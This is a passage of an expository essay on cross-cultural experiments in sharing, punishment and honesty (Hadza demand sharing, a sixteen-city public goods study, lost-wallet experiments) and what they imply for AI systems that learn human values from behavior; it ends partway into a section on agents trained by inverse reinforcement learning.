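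Suppose a hunter brings twelve kilos of meat to a camp of three households, including the hunter's own, and each household wants as much as it can get. The neighbors can see the meat and demand some, and the hunter would rather give up the meat than quarrel. The hunter therefore gives meat away until nobody has a visibly larger pile to complain about, which happens at four kilos each. An observer who recorded only the final shares would infer that all three households care a great deal about equality, although none does.

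Smith repeats reports that Hadza sometimes bring meat into camp after dark to avoid sharing it, and that some have asked to hide a carcass under a researcher's vehicle. A hunter who was averse to inequality would have no reason to do this. An AI system that inferred such an aversion from how hunters share during the day would offer the meat to others even when nobody was demanding it, which the hunter is trying to avoid.

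Demand sharing also helps explain whom the Hadza prefer to live with. Smith found only a weak preference for campmates of good character and a stronger one for good hunters. If campmates will make a man share anyway, the amount of meat he brings home matters more than his willingness to share it.

The game reproduces Hadza sharing imperfectly. People normally make demands face to face, and the other person can argue, stall or refuse. In the game, a player silently took tokens from someone who would never know who had taken them, which is closer to pilfering. The researchers acknowledge that this privacy removed the pressures that normally guide sharing. The Hadza may also not treat banana chips the way they treat meat. Stibbard-Hawkes says that they have very different ideas about sharing cash or grain.

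Taking does not always go with equal sharing, either. In the Agta study, Smith and colleagues also ran a game in which players could take rice from others. Players ended with 88 percent of the rice in camps where households did not share food mutually and 67 percent in camps where they did, so heavy taking was a sign of weak everyday reciprocity. Nobody has yet compared how much a Hadza player takes in the game with how often that person demands food in camp, though the researchers plan to compare people's play with their sharing.

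Market exposure had an effect that earlier games could not have detected. Players with more experience of schooling, wage work and Swahili culture took somewhat less when they had less than the other player, which left more inequality. Smith suggests that they may have learned to respect other people's property. In the earlier dictator games, people in market societies looked fairer because they gave more. The effect here was modest, but if it is real, the claim that markets make people fairer holds for unprompted giving but may not hold for the shares people end up with.

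### Whether people value the claims themselves

A Hadza hunter may resist each demand to share and still approve of a camp in which people can make demands, since some day the hunter will be the one with nothing. Similarly, a person can pay as little tax as the law allows and still vote to keep the tax. The hunter would then value the practice, or the security it brings, and private choices about tokens would not reveal that. Those choices are therefore not enough to conclude that equality in the camp is an accident that nobody wants.

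In Smith's ranking task, the Hadza agreed that generosity and hard work make for a good heart, even though they disagreed about who had one. In *Why hunt?*, Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and Apicella asked Hadza directly about their motives. People ranked reciprocity first among reasons for sharing food beyond the household, and complaints and requests from others very low. This is some evidence against the view that people share only because others demand it. But people may have answered in ways that made them look good, or they may share early enough that nobody has to ask. Even answers meant to look good show which motive people think does them credit, which is evidence about the norms they endorse as distinct from their conduct.

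The give-or-take researchers allow for this reading. They conclude that widespread sharing does not require a private preference for fairness, and that either demands or shared norms of fairness could maintain it. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, go further and propose redefining egalitarian societies as those whose circumstances let most people secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy. They list demand sharing among the processes that keep such societies relatively equal, along with pooling risk, building a good reputation and moving away.

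The best hunters' decision to stay in camp is weak evidence that they approve of demands for a share of their meat. They lose the most to these demands and are free to leave, but they would probably meet the same demands wherever they went. It would be more informative to ask people, before anyone knows who will come home with meat, whether they would rather live in a camp where others may demand a share or in one where each household keeps what it brings. If both good and poor hunters chose the camp with demands, it would be reasonable to say that they value the arrangement. If only the poor hunters chose it, the demands would look more like a contest that the majority usually wins.

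An AI assistant would face this problem as soon as more than one person in the camp used it. If it followed each hunter's private choices, it would help all of them hide their meat. Each hunter would get what he wanted on the night of a kill but couldn't count on a share after an unlucky hunt.

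## Cooperation and punishment across cities and countries

A Hadza can demand part of a campmate's meat, but players in an ordinary public goods game can't pressure each other unless the experimenter lets them pay to fine one another. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with and without fines among 1,120 undergraduates in sixteen cities. They chose students of similar age and social class to make it less likely that differences between cities came from differences in who played.

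Students played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Each student received 20 tokens a round, and every token put in the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. If everyone gave everything, each ended the round with 32. In the version with fines, students then saw what the others had given and could assign each of them up to ten deduction points. A point cost the sender one token and the receiver three, and nobody learned who had fined them.

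The table gives average contributions over the ten rounds, out of 20 tokens.

| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
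| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston without fines, but the Boston students gave nearly twice as much as those in Muscat with fines. Across the sixteen cities, the amounts given in the two versions have a correlation of only 0.42, so a system that ranked cities by how cooperative their students are would get quite different rankings from each version.

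### Fines for people who gave more

The cities differed mainly in how much students fined people who had given at least as much as the punisher, which Herrmann and colleagues call "antisocial punishment." Students in Boston did this least, followed by those in Melbourne and Nottingham. Students in Muscat did it most, followed by those in Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, students fined these people as harshly as they fined people who had given less than the punisher. Fines on people who had given less varied much less from city to city.

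Contributions were lower in cities where antisocial punishment was more common (a rank correlation of −0.90), and the option to fine raised them less. In five of the sixteen cities, the option made no statistically significant difference to contributions. The fines cannot be the whole cause of the low contributions, because students in cities with a lot of antisocial punishment already gave less in the first round of the version with fines, before anyone had been fined.

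Herrmann and colleagues compared the fines with the strength of civic norms and the rule of law in each country. They measured civic norms by how strongly survey respondents condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging on public transport. Their rule-of-law index covered courts, police, contracts and crime. Antisocial punishment was harsher where civic norms and the rule of law were weaker. Students fined low contributors more where civic norms were stronger, but those fines had no clear link with the rule of law.

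These links are less certain than the published significance levels suggest, because all the groups in a city share the same two national scores and the sixteen cities are in only fifteen countries. The market estimates from the second fifteen-society project have the same weakness. Antisocial punishment was also correlated with several other national measures, including one of individualism, so it is hard to say whether courts or civic norms in particular restrained the students.

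### Enforcement, revenge, rivalry or error

Suppose one student gives 16 tokens to the pot and another gives 6. Both receive the same amount back, so the second student ends up 10 tokens ahead. If the first student spends 3 tokens to fine the second, the second loses 9 and the lead shrinks to 4. The first student may want to make the other contribute more, may be angry, or may just dislike being behind.

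If the second student spends the 3 tokens instead, the lead grows from 10 to 16. This looks like rivalry, but it could also be revenge for a fine in an earlier round. Herrmann and colleagues add that the student may resent someone whose generosity makes others look bad, may want everyone to behave alike, or may be urging a fairly generous player to give more. The student may also have misunderstood the game. A reward function fitted to these fines could give the other player's money a negative weight in both cases, though only some of the motives involve wanting the other player to have less.

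Revenge is the best-supported explanation for antisocial punishment in the sixteen-city data. Students who had received more fines in one round imposed more antisocial punishment in the next, after accounting for what everyone had contributed. The link was clear in seven cities, weak in two and not statistically significant in the other seven. Students didn't know who had fined them, so those who wanted revenge had to guess, and high contributors were the most plausible guess.

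Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, designed six games to separate motives for punishment. In each, another player either took 20 pence or did nothing, and the participant could pay 10 pence to fine that player. In one game the thief was poorer than the victim even after stealing, while in another the theft put the thief ahead. Someone who wants revenge should fine the thief in both, but someone who minds being behind should do so only in the second. In the other four games, a computer decided whether to steal, the victim was a third person, the theft made the two players equal, or the fine took away only as much as it cost the participant.

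The participants were 2,010 adults from representative samples in Britain and the United States. About 43 percent never fined anyone. Another 13 percent fined exactly as expected of people who dislike being behind or dislike inequality in general. Only 2.5 percent exactly matched a pattern for deterrence, norm enforcement or revenge, and 41 percent matched none of the patterns.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the importance of inequality. A participant who fined only once in twelve choices, in the game where theft put the thief ahead, was counted as disliking being behind, whatever the actual reason. Participants also played each game only once, so they had nobody to deter. Still, many people evidently pay for fines without trying to change anyone's behavior. *Punishment*, a review of the field, cites similar evidence from a one-shot public goods game, in which people who contributed nothing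 fined others as much as contributors did.

In Claessens and colleagues' study, some participants fined harmless players in some of the games, but nobody fined only harmless players. Participants fined harmless players no less often when the fine cost them as much as it took from the other player, and so could not improve their relative position. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't explain these fines. Participants who said they had wanted to punish harmless people also tended to say they had decided at random (a correlation of 0.58), which suggests carelessness. But the study took place in Britain and the United States, which are home to two of the three cities with the least antisocial punishment, so the findings may not apply to Muscat.

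*Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* compares players in the United States and India in a similar stealing game. Fines on players who had stolen nothing were about ten times as common in India. Indian players fined thieves and non-thieves about equally unless theft left the victim with less than the thief. Random choices could produce this pattern, but Indian players fined more when theft did leave the victim with less, so they were paying attention to at least part of the game.

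Other experiments changed the game and kept the population the same. *The cost of noise* reports that players imposed more antisocial punishment when the effect of a fine was partly random. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports that players in a prisoner's dilemma imposed more antisocial punishment when cooperation was common. The pattern across cities is the reverse, possibly because players who are fined for giving have a reason to stop.

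In *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, Fatas and Mateu (2015) ran experiments in Southern Europe, where earlier studies had found a lot of antisocial punishment. Antisocial punishment again undermined cooperation in the standard public goods game. When the rules were changed so that the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, fines raised contributions substantially and players used fewer of them. Under this rule, contributing more than the others earns the group nothing and a low contributor holds everyone back, so players had different reasons to fine each other than in the standard game. A system that had learned from the first game that fines are harmful in this region would have given bad advice for the second.

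What a system should do on a student's behalf depends on why the student fines others. If an Athens student fines out of revenge, the system should fine only after someone has fined the student. If the student fines out of rivalry, it should fine whenever that is cheap, and if the student misread the instructions, it should not fine at all. The sixteen-city data make revenge more likely than the other two explanations in several cities, but we can't tell from them why a particular student fined.

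### Confusion in public goods games

Contributions raise a similar problem, because someone may put tokens in the pot after wrongly concluding that this will earn them more money. Most groups in the sixteen cities gave less and less in the version without fines, as groups have in many other experiments. One explanation is that some people are willing to cooperate if others do, and they stop when others disappoint them. The other is that confused players gradually learn that giving costs them money.

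Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the effects of disappointment and learning with 616 participants in Lausanne. After each round, some groups saw what their other members had contributed, while other groups saw only their own earnings. Disappointment should depend on seeing contributions, and learning on seeing earnings. Contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent among those who saw their earnings, and from 47 to 29 percent among those who saw the contributions. Showing earnings alongside contributions also sped up the decline, though a player who understood the rules could have worked out the earnings anyway.

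Before these rounds, the participants played once with computers that chose at random. They knew that no person would gain from what they gave, but 82 percent still gave something. The average contribution was 41 percent of their money, not far below the first round with people. Afterwards, only 25 percent correctly answered that a player's most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what others give.

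This also casts doubt on some of the stable individual differences described earlier. Burton-Chellew had found that people divide into the same types when their partners are computers, and in *Giving money* (University of Oxford) he describes many "conditional cooperators" as confused people who seem to think generosity will make them money. Students who stay the same type for five months could therefore just be misunderstanding the game the same way each time.

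Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*. They required participants to answer every question about the game correctly before starting, and by their own measure at most 4 percent still misunderstood it. They suggest that people who give to computers may be following a social norm.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74 percent of participants in Wang and colleagues' second study still answered Burton-Chellew's question incorrectly. That question may detect another mistake, the belief that one player's contribution can influence the others in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison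 group with the usual, shorter instructions. They also report that measured confusion changes substantially when players take from the pot instead of giving to it. Some framing effects in public goods games may therefore come from changes in how well players understand the game.

*Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* describes the best evidence against the idea that players give because they are confused. In the experiment, some players received explicit information about which strategies earn the most for themselves and for the group. This made no statistically significant difference to what they gave or how they responded to others. If players had been giving by mistake, we would expect the informed players to give less.

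Unless players ignored or misread the information, some must have had another reason to give. But the money that people gave to computers is hard to dismiss. Confusion probably explains a good part of what newcomers contribute, and a system that treats all of these contributions as concern for others will overestimate that concern. Herrmann and colleagues did not include a game with computers, so we don't know whether confusion also contributed to the differences between cities. An experimenter could test this by adding one round with computers in each city.

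### How much societies differ

A comparison of sixteen cities chosen for their variety may exaggerate cultural differences. Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, combined 1,506 studies of cooperation among strangers in 70 societies. After adjusting for ten features of the studies, they found very little variation between societies. They had registered 17 hypotheses in advance about factors such as the rule of law, religion, trust and collectivism, and none of these factors explained differences in cooperation. Results from 41 American states were similar.

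In their meta-analysis, *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (2004), Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders behaved differently across regions of the world but proposers did not. With one exception, standard measures of national culture did not explain the differences. This is a little like the result from the sixteen cities, where students differed more in how they treated others' contributions than in what they contributed when nobody could fine them.

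Spadaro and colleagues analyzed how much people cooperate, not whom they punish, so their result conflicts less with the sixteen-city study than it first seems. In that study, the highest and lowest city averages for contributions differed by 12.3 tokens with fines but only 6.6 without. The lowest average without fines came from Melbourne, where the rule of law is strong.

A meta-analysis can also miss real differences between countries, because the studies it combines vary in their procedures. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, combined 84 runs of the trust game and found that differences in procedure explained about 40 percent of the variation in trust. Variation that large can hide modest differences between countries. Adjusting for procedure helps, but if researchers in one country mostly use one procedure, the adjustment may also remove part of the real difference between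 that country and others.

Studies that give the same task to people in many countries avoid much of this problem, and they find more variation. ProSocial World (2021) summarizes one by Romano and colleagues, in which cooperation with strangers varied between nations, especially between culturally distant ones. The tendency to favor compatriots varied much less. In more recent global evidence, based on carefully translated and tested questions, 69 percent of people were willing to cooperate with a stranger from their own country. National figures ranged from 28 to 92 percent, a wider spread than chance would produce.

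Even so, nationality is a poor guide to an individual. In a country at the global average, nearly a third of people would not cooperate, while in the least cooperative country more than a quarter would. The sixteen-city data look similar at the level of groups. A group's first contributions and its two kinds of fines explain about 60 percent of the variation in what it gave later, and adding the name of the city raises this only to 67 percent. (The city may matter more than those seven points suggest, since it also affects how a group starts and whom its members fine.)

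The choice of societies affects how important culture looks. Suppose ultimatum offers within each society have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the societies' means have a standard deviation of 8 points, as they roughly did in the fifteen small-scale societies, differences between societies make up 8²/(8² + 20²), or about 14 percent, of the total variance. If the means have a standard deviation of 3 points, the share falls to 2 percent, although people within each society differ as much as before.

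Researchers chose the small-scale societies for their very different ways of life, from foraging and whaling to wage work. University students are similar in age and schooling wherever they live, and most are used to tests, written instructions and dealing with strangers. Comparing students makes it easier to rule out other explanations for a difference between countries, but it leaves out many of the people who would make the countries differ. So the Machiguenga and the whalers of Lamalera can differ a great deal even though students in two capitals hardly differ. A system meant for everyone in a country shouldn't rely on either comparison.

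### Replication in laboratory economics

Some reported differences will also disappear when other researchers repeat the experiment. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments published in two leading economics journals between 2011 and 2014. They chose samples large enough to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting each original effect. If every effect had been real and accurately measured, 16 or 17 of the repeated experiments should have succeeded.

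Replications of 18 economics experiments produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction in 11 cases. Three of the other seven came fairly close, and four had effects near zero. On average, effects were 66 percent of their original size. The replication rate was somewhat higher by other measures of success. This is a decent record, and better than the 36 percent that a similar project found in psychology, though 18 experiments are too few for a firm comparison between the fields.

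Results with larger samples and stronger statistical evidence replicated more often. Only one of the eight results with an original p-value below 0.01 failed to replicate. Many of the cross-cultural results in earlier sections, such as the effect of naming the fund in Kamchatka, had small samples and only just reached significance. It seems reasonable to expect these effects to shrink by at least a third, and some to disappear. Repeat measurements among the Tsimane' and retests of individual Hadza have already given reason for caution.

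Replicating a result in one population does not show that it holds in others, which an AI system may need to know. Before 2008, experiments with similar rules in the United States and Western Europe had always found that letting players fine each other raised contributions. Running the game again in Boston would probably have produced the same result, but these findings were not evidence that people elsewhere use fines to support cooperation. If a system had learned from those experiments and introduced fines among students in Athens or Riyadh, the students would have paid to reduce each other's earnings without contributing any more to the pot.

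Similar behavior in many countries is not enough to show a shared value either. Students in Boston and Muscat gave nearly the same amount when there were no fines, but once players could fine each other, the two groups treated generous players very differently. Some students may have given because they cared about the group, some because they expected others to give, and some because they thought giving would earn them more money. To test for a shared value, researchers would need to measure what people in each place expect from others and how well they understand the game, and check whether people who give for the same reason also respond alike when the rules change.

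## Lost wallets in forty countries

For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues turned in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets to front-desk workers in 355 cities in 40 countries. The students in the sixteen cities knew that an experimenter was recording their choices, but these workers had no reason to think so when a stranger handed them a wallet.

A research assistant walked into a bank, museum, post office, hotel, police station or similar place, claimed to have found a wallet around the corner, asked an employee to take care of it and left. The wallet was a transparent card case with a key, a grocery list in the local language and three business cards with a local man's name and an email address unique to that wallet. Some wallets also held $13.45 in local currency, adjusted for purchasing power. The researchers counted a wallet as reported if someone wrote to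 its email address within 100 days.

Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those with money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries, and it was not significantly lower in any country. National rates ranged from 14 percent in China to 76 percent in Switzerland. Most of this variation remained after the researchers adjusted for national income.

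In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 academic economists to predict the American results.

| Money in the wallet | Reported in the three countries | Public's prediction | Economists' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

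Only 18 percent of the public and 29 percent of the economists predicted that people would be more likely to report a lost wallet if it held more money. The public expected people to act more selfishly as the amount rose, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for accurate predictions. A system that learned about honesty from people's beliefs about each other would probably make the same mistake.

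### Why more money brought more emails

Suppose an employee values a dollar in the owner's pocket at 30 cents. Adding $13.45 to the wallet makes keeping it worth $13.45 more to the employee, but makes returning it worth only about $4 more. Employees should therefore report fewer wallets. Because reporting actually rose, a system that fitted only a weight on the employee's money and a weight on the owner's would have to infer that people care more about a stranger's dollar than their own.

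Cohn and colleagues propose that people also dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and that this dislike grows with the amount of money. In surveys in the three countries, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Adding a key made no clear difference to that feeling. Yet employees were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key, which is useful only to the owner, so they also seem to have cared about the owner's loss.

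Fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation, because security cameras and bystanders made little difference to the effect of money. The researchers found no sign that people expected a larger reward for returning more money. The wallets the researchers collected still held more than 98 percent of the money, so employees were not reporting wallets and keeping the cash. According to Discover, the researchers collected wallets only in the Czech Republic and Switzerland, so the figure may be lower elsewhere.

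The case for theft aversion is weaker than it looks because it assumes that an employee who sends no email keeps the money. Some employees may just put the wallet in a drawer. They gain nothing from the money, and a larger sum gives them more reason to email the owner, so concern for the owner is enough to explain the result in their case.

### From the laboratory to the street

None of the employees played an economic game, so the wallets cannot show whether people who share in the laboratory are also honest outside it. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, gave reasons to doubt that laboratory generosity carries over. They write a person's utility as

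U = M(a, v, n, s) + W(a, v).

Here *W* is the effect of an action *a* on the person's wealth when the stakes are *v*. *M* is the moral gain or loss from the action, and it also depends on social norms, *n*, and on how closely others are watching, *s*. Players know that a researcher is recording their choices, so they are likely to behave better than they would unobserved. Laboratory games also differ from ordinary life in their context, their stakes and the people who volunteer for them.

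Levitt and List expected money to matter more relative to fairness as the stakes rise, but they allowed for exceptions. Breaking a norm also becomes a more serious wrong as the stakes rise, which is why people forgive shoplifting more readily than embezzling millions. The wallets appear to be an exception, at least up to $94.

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) compared how 363 volunteers at the London School of Economics behaved in games and outside them. The volunteers played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On a later day, as they left the laboratory with £30 in small notes and coins, an assistant asked each of them for one of five favors: to help with some boxes, lend a phone, or donate to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory.

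Only one of the 48 correlations between choices in the games and responses to these requests was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. In the published version, one of 40 was significant, and none were after correction for the number of tests, according to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*. But only 44 to 73 people faced each request, so the experiment would usually have missed a true correlation of 0.2. A weak link is therefore quite possible, as among the Tsimane', though a strong one is unlikely.

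Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.14 between behavior in games and behavior in the field. Behavior in the games therefore accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in field behavior, and publication bias may have inflated that figure.

The games can predict behavior much better if they resemble the situation they are meant to predict. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, had people, mostly students, play one or two of four versions of the dictator game. A few days later, a woman with a charity bucket asked them for a donation as they crossed a square. Gifts in the standard game correlated with these donations at 0.21. Making a charity the recipient did not raise the correlation. When players also had to earn the money first, it rose to about 0.58, and it reached 0.65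 when they gave to an assistant with a bucket at the laboratory door.

By that point, though, the game and the field situation were almost identical, so the 0.65 mainly shows that people respond similarly when asked for a charity donation twice within days. The more realistic games were no better at predicting who would follow up an email about volunteering a few weeks later. To learn how someone gives to charity, a system should therefore observe them doing so, but it should not assume that this shows how generous they are in general.

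### Emails and safekeeping in China

Cohn told Discover it made sense that people in more collectivist cultures would be less honest, because they may be honest with their own group but not with strangers. The wallet results support this only if an honest employee in those cultures would email the wallet's owner.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China and also checked whether they could get the wallets back. They used 496 wallets in ten cities. The blogger hereticalinsights, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, gives their results:

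| Outcome | Without money | With money |
|---|---|---|
| Someone emailed the owner | 22.2% | 32.7% |
| Researchers recovered the wallet | 77.0% | 78.6% |
| Researchers recovered it with nothing missing | 75.0% | 65.7% |

The recovery rates suggest that most employees had kept the wallet safe for its owner. Yang and colleagues describe the email rates as similar to the original study's, but the average is about twice the original 14 percent. So the estimate for China was not very stable even by the original measure.

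Yang and colleagues attributed the gap between emailing and safekeeping to collectivism. In their national survey, 85 percent of respondents considered safekeeping part of civic honesty, and 62 percent said the same of contacting the owner. They also reported that employees in more collectivist provinces were more likely to keep wallets safe.

Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, three of the original researchers, disputed this in a published reply and in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*. One measure of collectivism was the share of a province's farmland planted with rice. The regression also included a separate term for each city, and these terms already account for every difference between cities, leaving nothing for rice to explain. The estimated effect of rice then depends on which city the software uses as its baseline. It was 0.46 with Beijing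 and −1.99 with Shanghai. After removing the city terms, the researchers tried 4,400 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect of collectivism in any of them.

Some of the Chinese researchers responded in *Reply to Tannenbaum et al*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023). According to hereticalinsights, they argued that they had used provincial figures, not city figures, and that their sample was too small for a null result to show much. Their point about sample size is fair, but using provincial figures doesn't solve the problem, because each city lies in only one province. For now, the evidence within China does not support the collectivism explanation, but the recovery rates do not depend on that explanation.

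Tannenbaum and colleagues also defend emails as the better sign of honesty. When employees had emailed, 88 percent of wallets came back with nothing missing, compared with 64 percent when they had not. This suggests that the employees who emailed were more reliable. But the original experiment would have counted every wallet without an email as unreported, including the 64 percent that came back complete.

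Wallets with money were recovered complete less often than wallets without it, but this is not good evidence that money made people less honest. As Tannenbaum and colleagues point out, nobody can take cash from a wallet that has none, so the comparison can reveal would-be thieves only among people who received money. In their simulations, this alone produced a statistically significant difference 41 percent of the time, instead of the usual 5 percent. Zhang and colleagues objected that the simulations included impossible cases, but the argument holds without them.

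Email may also have been the wrong way to reach the owner. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) argue that research on honesty has to take account of local customs. They replaced the email address with a code that opened a page in WeChat, the messaging app most Chinese people use daily, and turned in 660 wallets without money in Beijing and Shanghai. Fifty-nine percent of employees phoned the owner. In the original experiment, 7 percent of employees in China who received a wallet without money emailed the owner.

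Hung and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly, because their study changed other parts of the design and had no email group. A code on a sticker may also be a stronger prompt than a business card. Still, a gap of 52 points makes it hard to treat the 7 percent as a measure of how many employees cared about the owner.

Their online experiment suggests another reason why money could increase reporting. Chinese participants were more likely to suspect a scam when the wallet held no money than when it held a lot, so some employees may have ignored wallets without money out of caution. A message that the wallet was not a scam reduced the share who phoned to 47 percent, from 63 percent without any message.

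### Surveys and wallets

In *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us about Social Capital?*, Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues compared the wallet results with eight survey measures. They found that the email rates were substantially related to what people in each country say about trust and morality, which we would not expect if the rates mostly reflected office habits. The table shows how many points higher the reporting rate was where the survey score was one standard deviation higher.

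| Survey measure | Difference in reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Belief that a stranger would return a lost item | 10.7 points |
| Choosing tolerance and respect as important qualities to teach children | 10.2 points |
| Belief that most people can be trusted | 9.5 points |
| Moral values that apply to everyone, not just one's own group | 6.8 points |
| Disapproval of benefit fraud, fare dodging and bribes | 6.4 points |
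| Trust, reciprocity and altruism in the Global Preference Survey | Not clearly different from zero |

Stated and observed values can therefore agree, at least when researchers compare whole countries. The correlation between the common trust question and reporting rates is 0.58, so trust accounts for about a third of the variation between countries. This does not show that an employee who claims to value honesty will return a wallet, because the people who answered the surveys were not the employees who received wallets. The first and third measures are beliefs about other people rather than values.

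The measures that failed are the ones most like economic games. The altruism score is based partly on how much of an unexpected €1,000 a person would donate, which is close to a dictator game. Its designers chose the trust question because it predicts how people play trust games. At the country level, too, sharing a windfall seems to have little to do with returning a stranger's property.

Tannenbaum and colleagues report checks suggesting that variation in email use does not explain the differences between countries. This supports the general pattern, but a check across 40 countries could easily miss a problem in one. China is the obvious candidate because it ranks among the most trusting countries on the common trust question yet came last in the wallet experiment.

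Hereticalinsights also cites work by the sociologist Jan Delhey and colleagues, who argue that "most people" in the trust question usually refers to strangers in individualist cultures and to family and friends in collectivist ones. After they adjusted for this, China's score fell sharply. If they are right, China's survey score was too high for much the same reason that its wallet score was too low: researchers assumed that people everywhere would understand the question, or handle the wallet, as they themselves would.

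### Choosing which action to count

The original researchers had already run into this problem in Japan. They planned to include the country, but in pilot tests people took the wallets to nearby police booths instead of contacting the owner. According to a statement by Tannenbaum that hereticalinsights quotes, this made it almost impossible to match wallets to the places where the researchers had left them, so they dropped Japan. If they had counted only emails there, the Japanese might have looked very dishonest.

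An AI system that learned from the wallet data would face the same difficulty. The data separate employees who emailed from those who did not, but the second group includes people who stole the money, locked the wallet in a drawer or gave it to a colleague. Zhang and colleagues report that several employees shared responsibility for the wallet in 81 percent of cases. Handing in more wallets would not help the system tell these people apart, because the researchers decided what to record before the experiment began.

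There is still a case for counting emails. The assistants said they had found the wallet outside the building, so its owner might not know to ask there, and keeping it in a drawer would do little to return it. But even if we think the employee should have written, we can still reject the conclusion that an employee who didn't was indifferent or dishonest.

One remedy is to ask people in each place what a decent person would do with a lost wallet and record all the actions they name. Even then, the answers may conflict. In the Chinese national survey, 62 percent of respondents considered it dishonest not to contact the owner, but only 39 percent of the employees who had received a wallet agreed. Those employees had just learned they were part of a study, and more than a quarter gave no answer. The wallet experiments can't determine whose standard an AI system should use, so its designer would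 have to choose.

We also don't know where China would rank if researchers counted safekeeping everywhere. Its recovery rate of about 78 percent and Switzerland's reporting rate of 76 percent measure different things. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, which records attempts to repeat the experiment, lists only the attempt in China. Until researchers also go back for unreported wallets in Switzerland, a system has no sound basis for ranking the two countries by honesty.

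## An AI that learned altruism from two groups of players

The wallet researchers had to decide in advance which action would count as honest. Developers of a system that learns values from behavior make a similar decision when they choose which parts of the behavior the system takes into account. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded Latino and white Americans playing a cooking game in which they could help a partner in a worse position, then used inverse reinforcement learning to train one AI agent on each group.

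### Onions across a bridge

The game was a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks work in adjoining kitchens, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup delivered. A soup takes three onions. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The left cook can spare the other cook the walk by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this leaves the left cook less time to make soup.

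The 300 participants, 190 white and 110 Latino, came from three online recruitment platforms. Each received $2 for about ten minutes, whatever their score. They played three 60-second rounds, first on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. Their partner was always a bot, though nobody told them so. When it played on the right, the bot called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round, the bot gave onions to half of the participants and never gave any to the other half.

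In the first round, Latino participants gave an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and white participants gave 0.14. The published standard deviations imply a 95 percent range of about 0.04 to 0.16 for the difference. The University of Washington's *can machines learn morality* (2025) calls the altruistic responses "far more pronounced" among the Latino participants, which is too strong, because group membership accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in sharing. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the article, reports that group, gender, age and political orientation together explain only 8 percent.

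Some of the gap may reflect gender rather than culture. Men gave more, and they made up 48 percent of the Latino participants but 22 percent of the white ones. Oliveira and colleagues describe the effect of gender as twice the size of the group difference. If that means about 0.2 onions per soup, the gender imbalance would account for about half of the gap. The group difference remained statistically significant after they controlled for gender, but they trained the agents on the unadjusted data.

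The reported averages also seem too low to be gifts per soup. In the first round, participants carried 476 onions to the bridge and 2,482 to their own pots, enough for about 827 soups. That is at least 0.58 gifts per soup, around three times the reported averages. Averaging over players instead of onions might explain part of the gap, but gifts per cooked onion come to 0.19, which is much closer to the reported figures. A mislabeled unit would not change which group gave more.

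### How the agents learned a reward

The researchers split the first round into 2,958 trips. Each trip starts when a participant picks up an onion and ends when the participant drops it in the pot or on the bridge. A state is the situation in the kitchen at one moment, and an action is moving, turning, picking something up, or putting it down.

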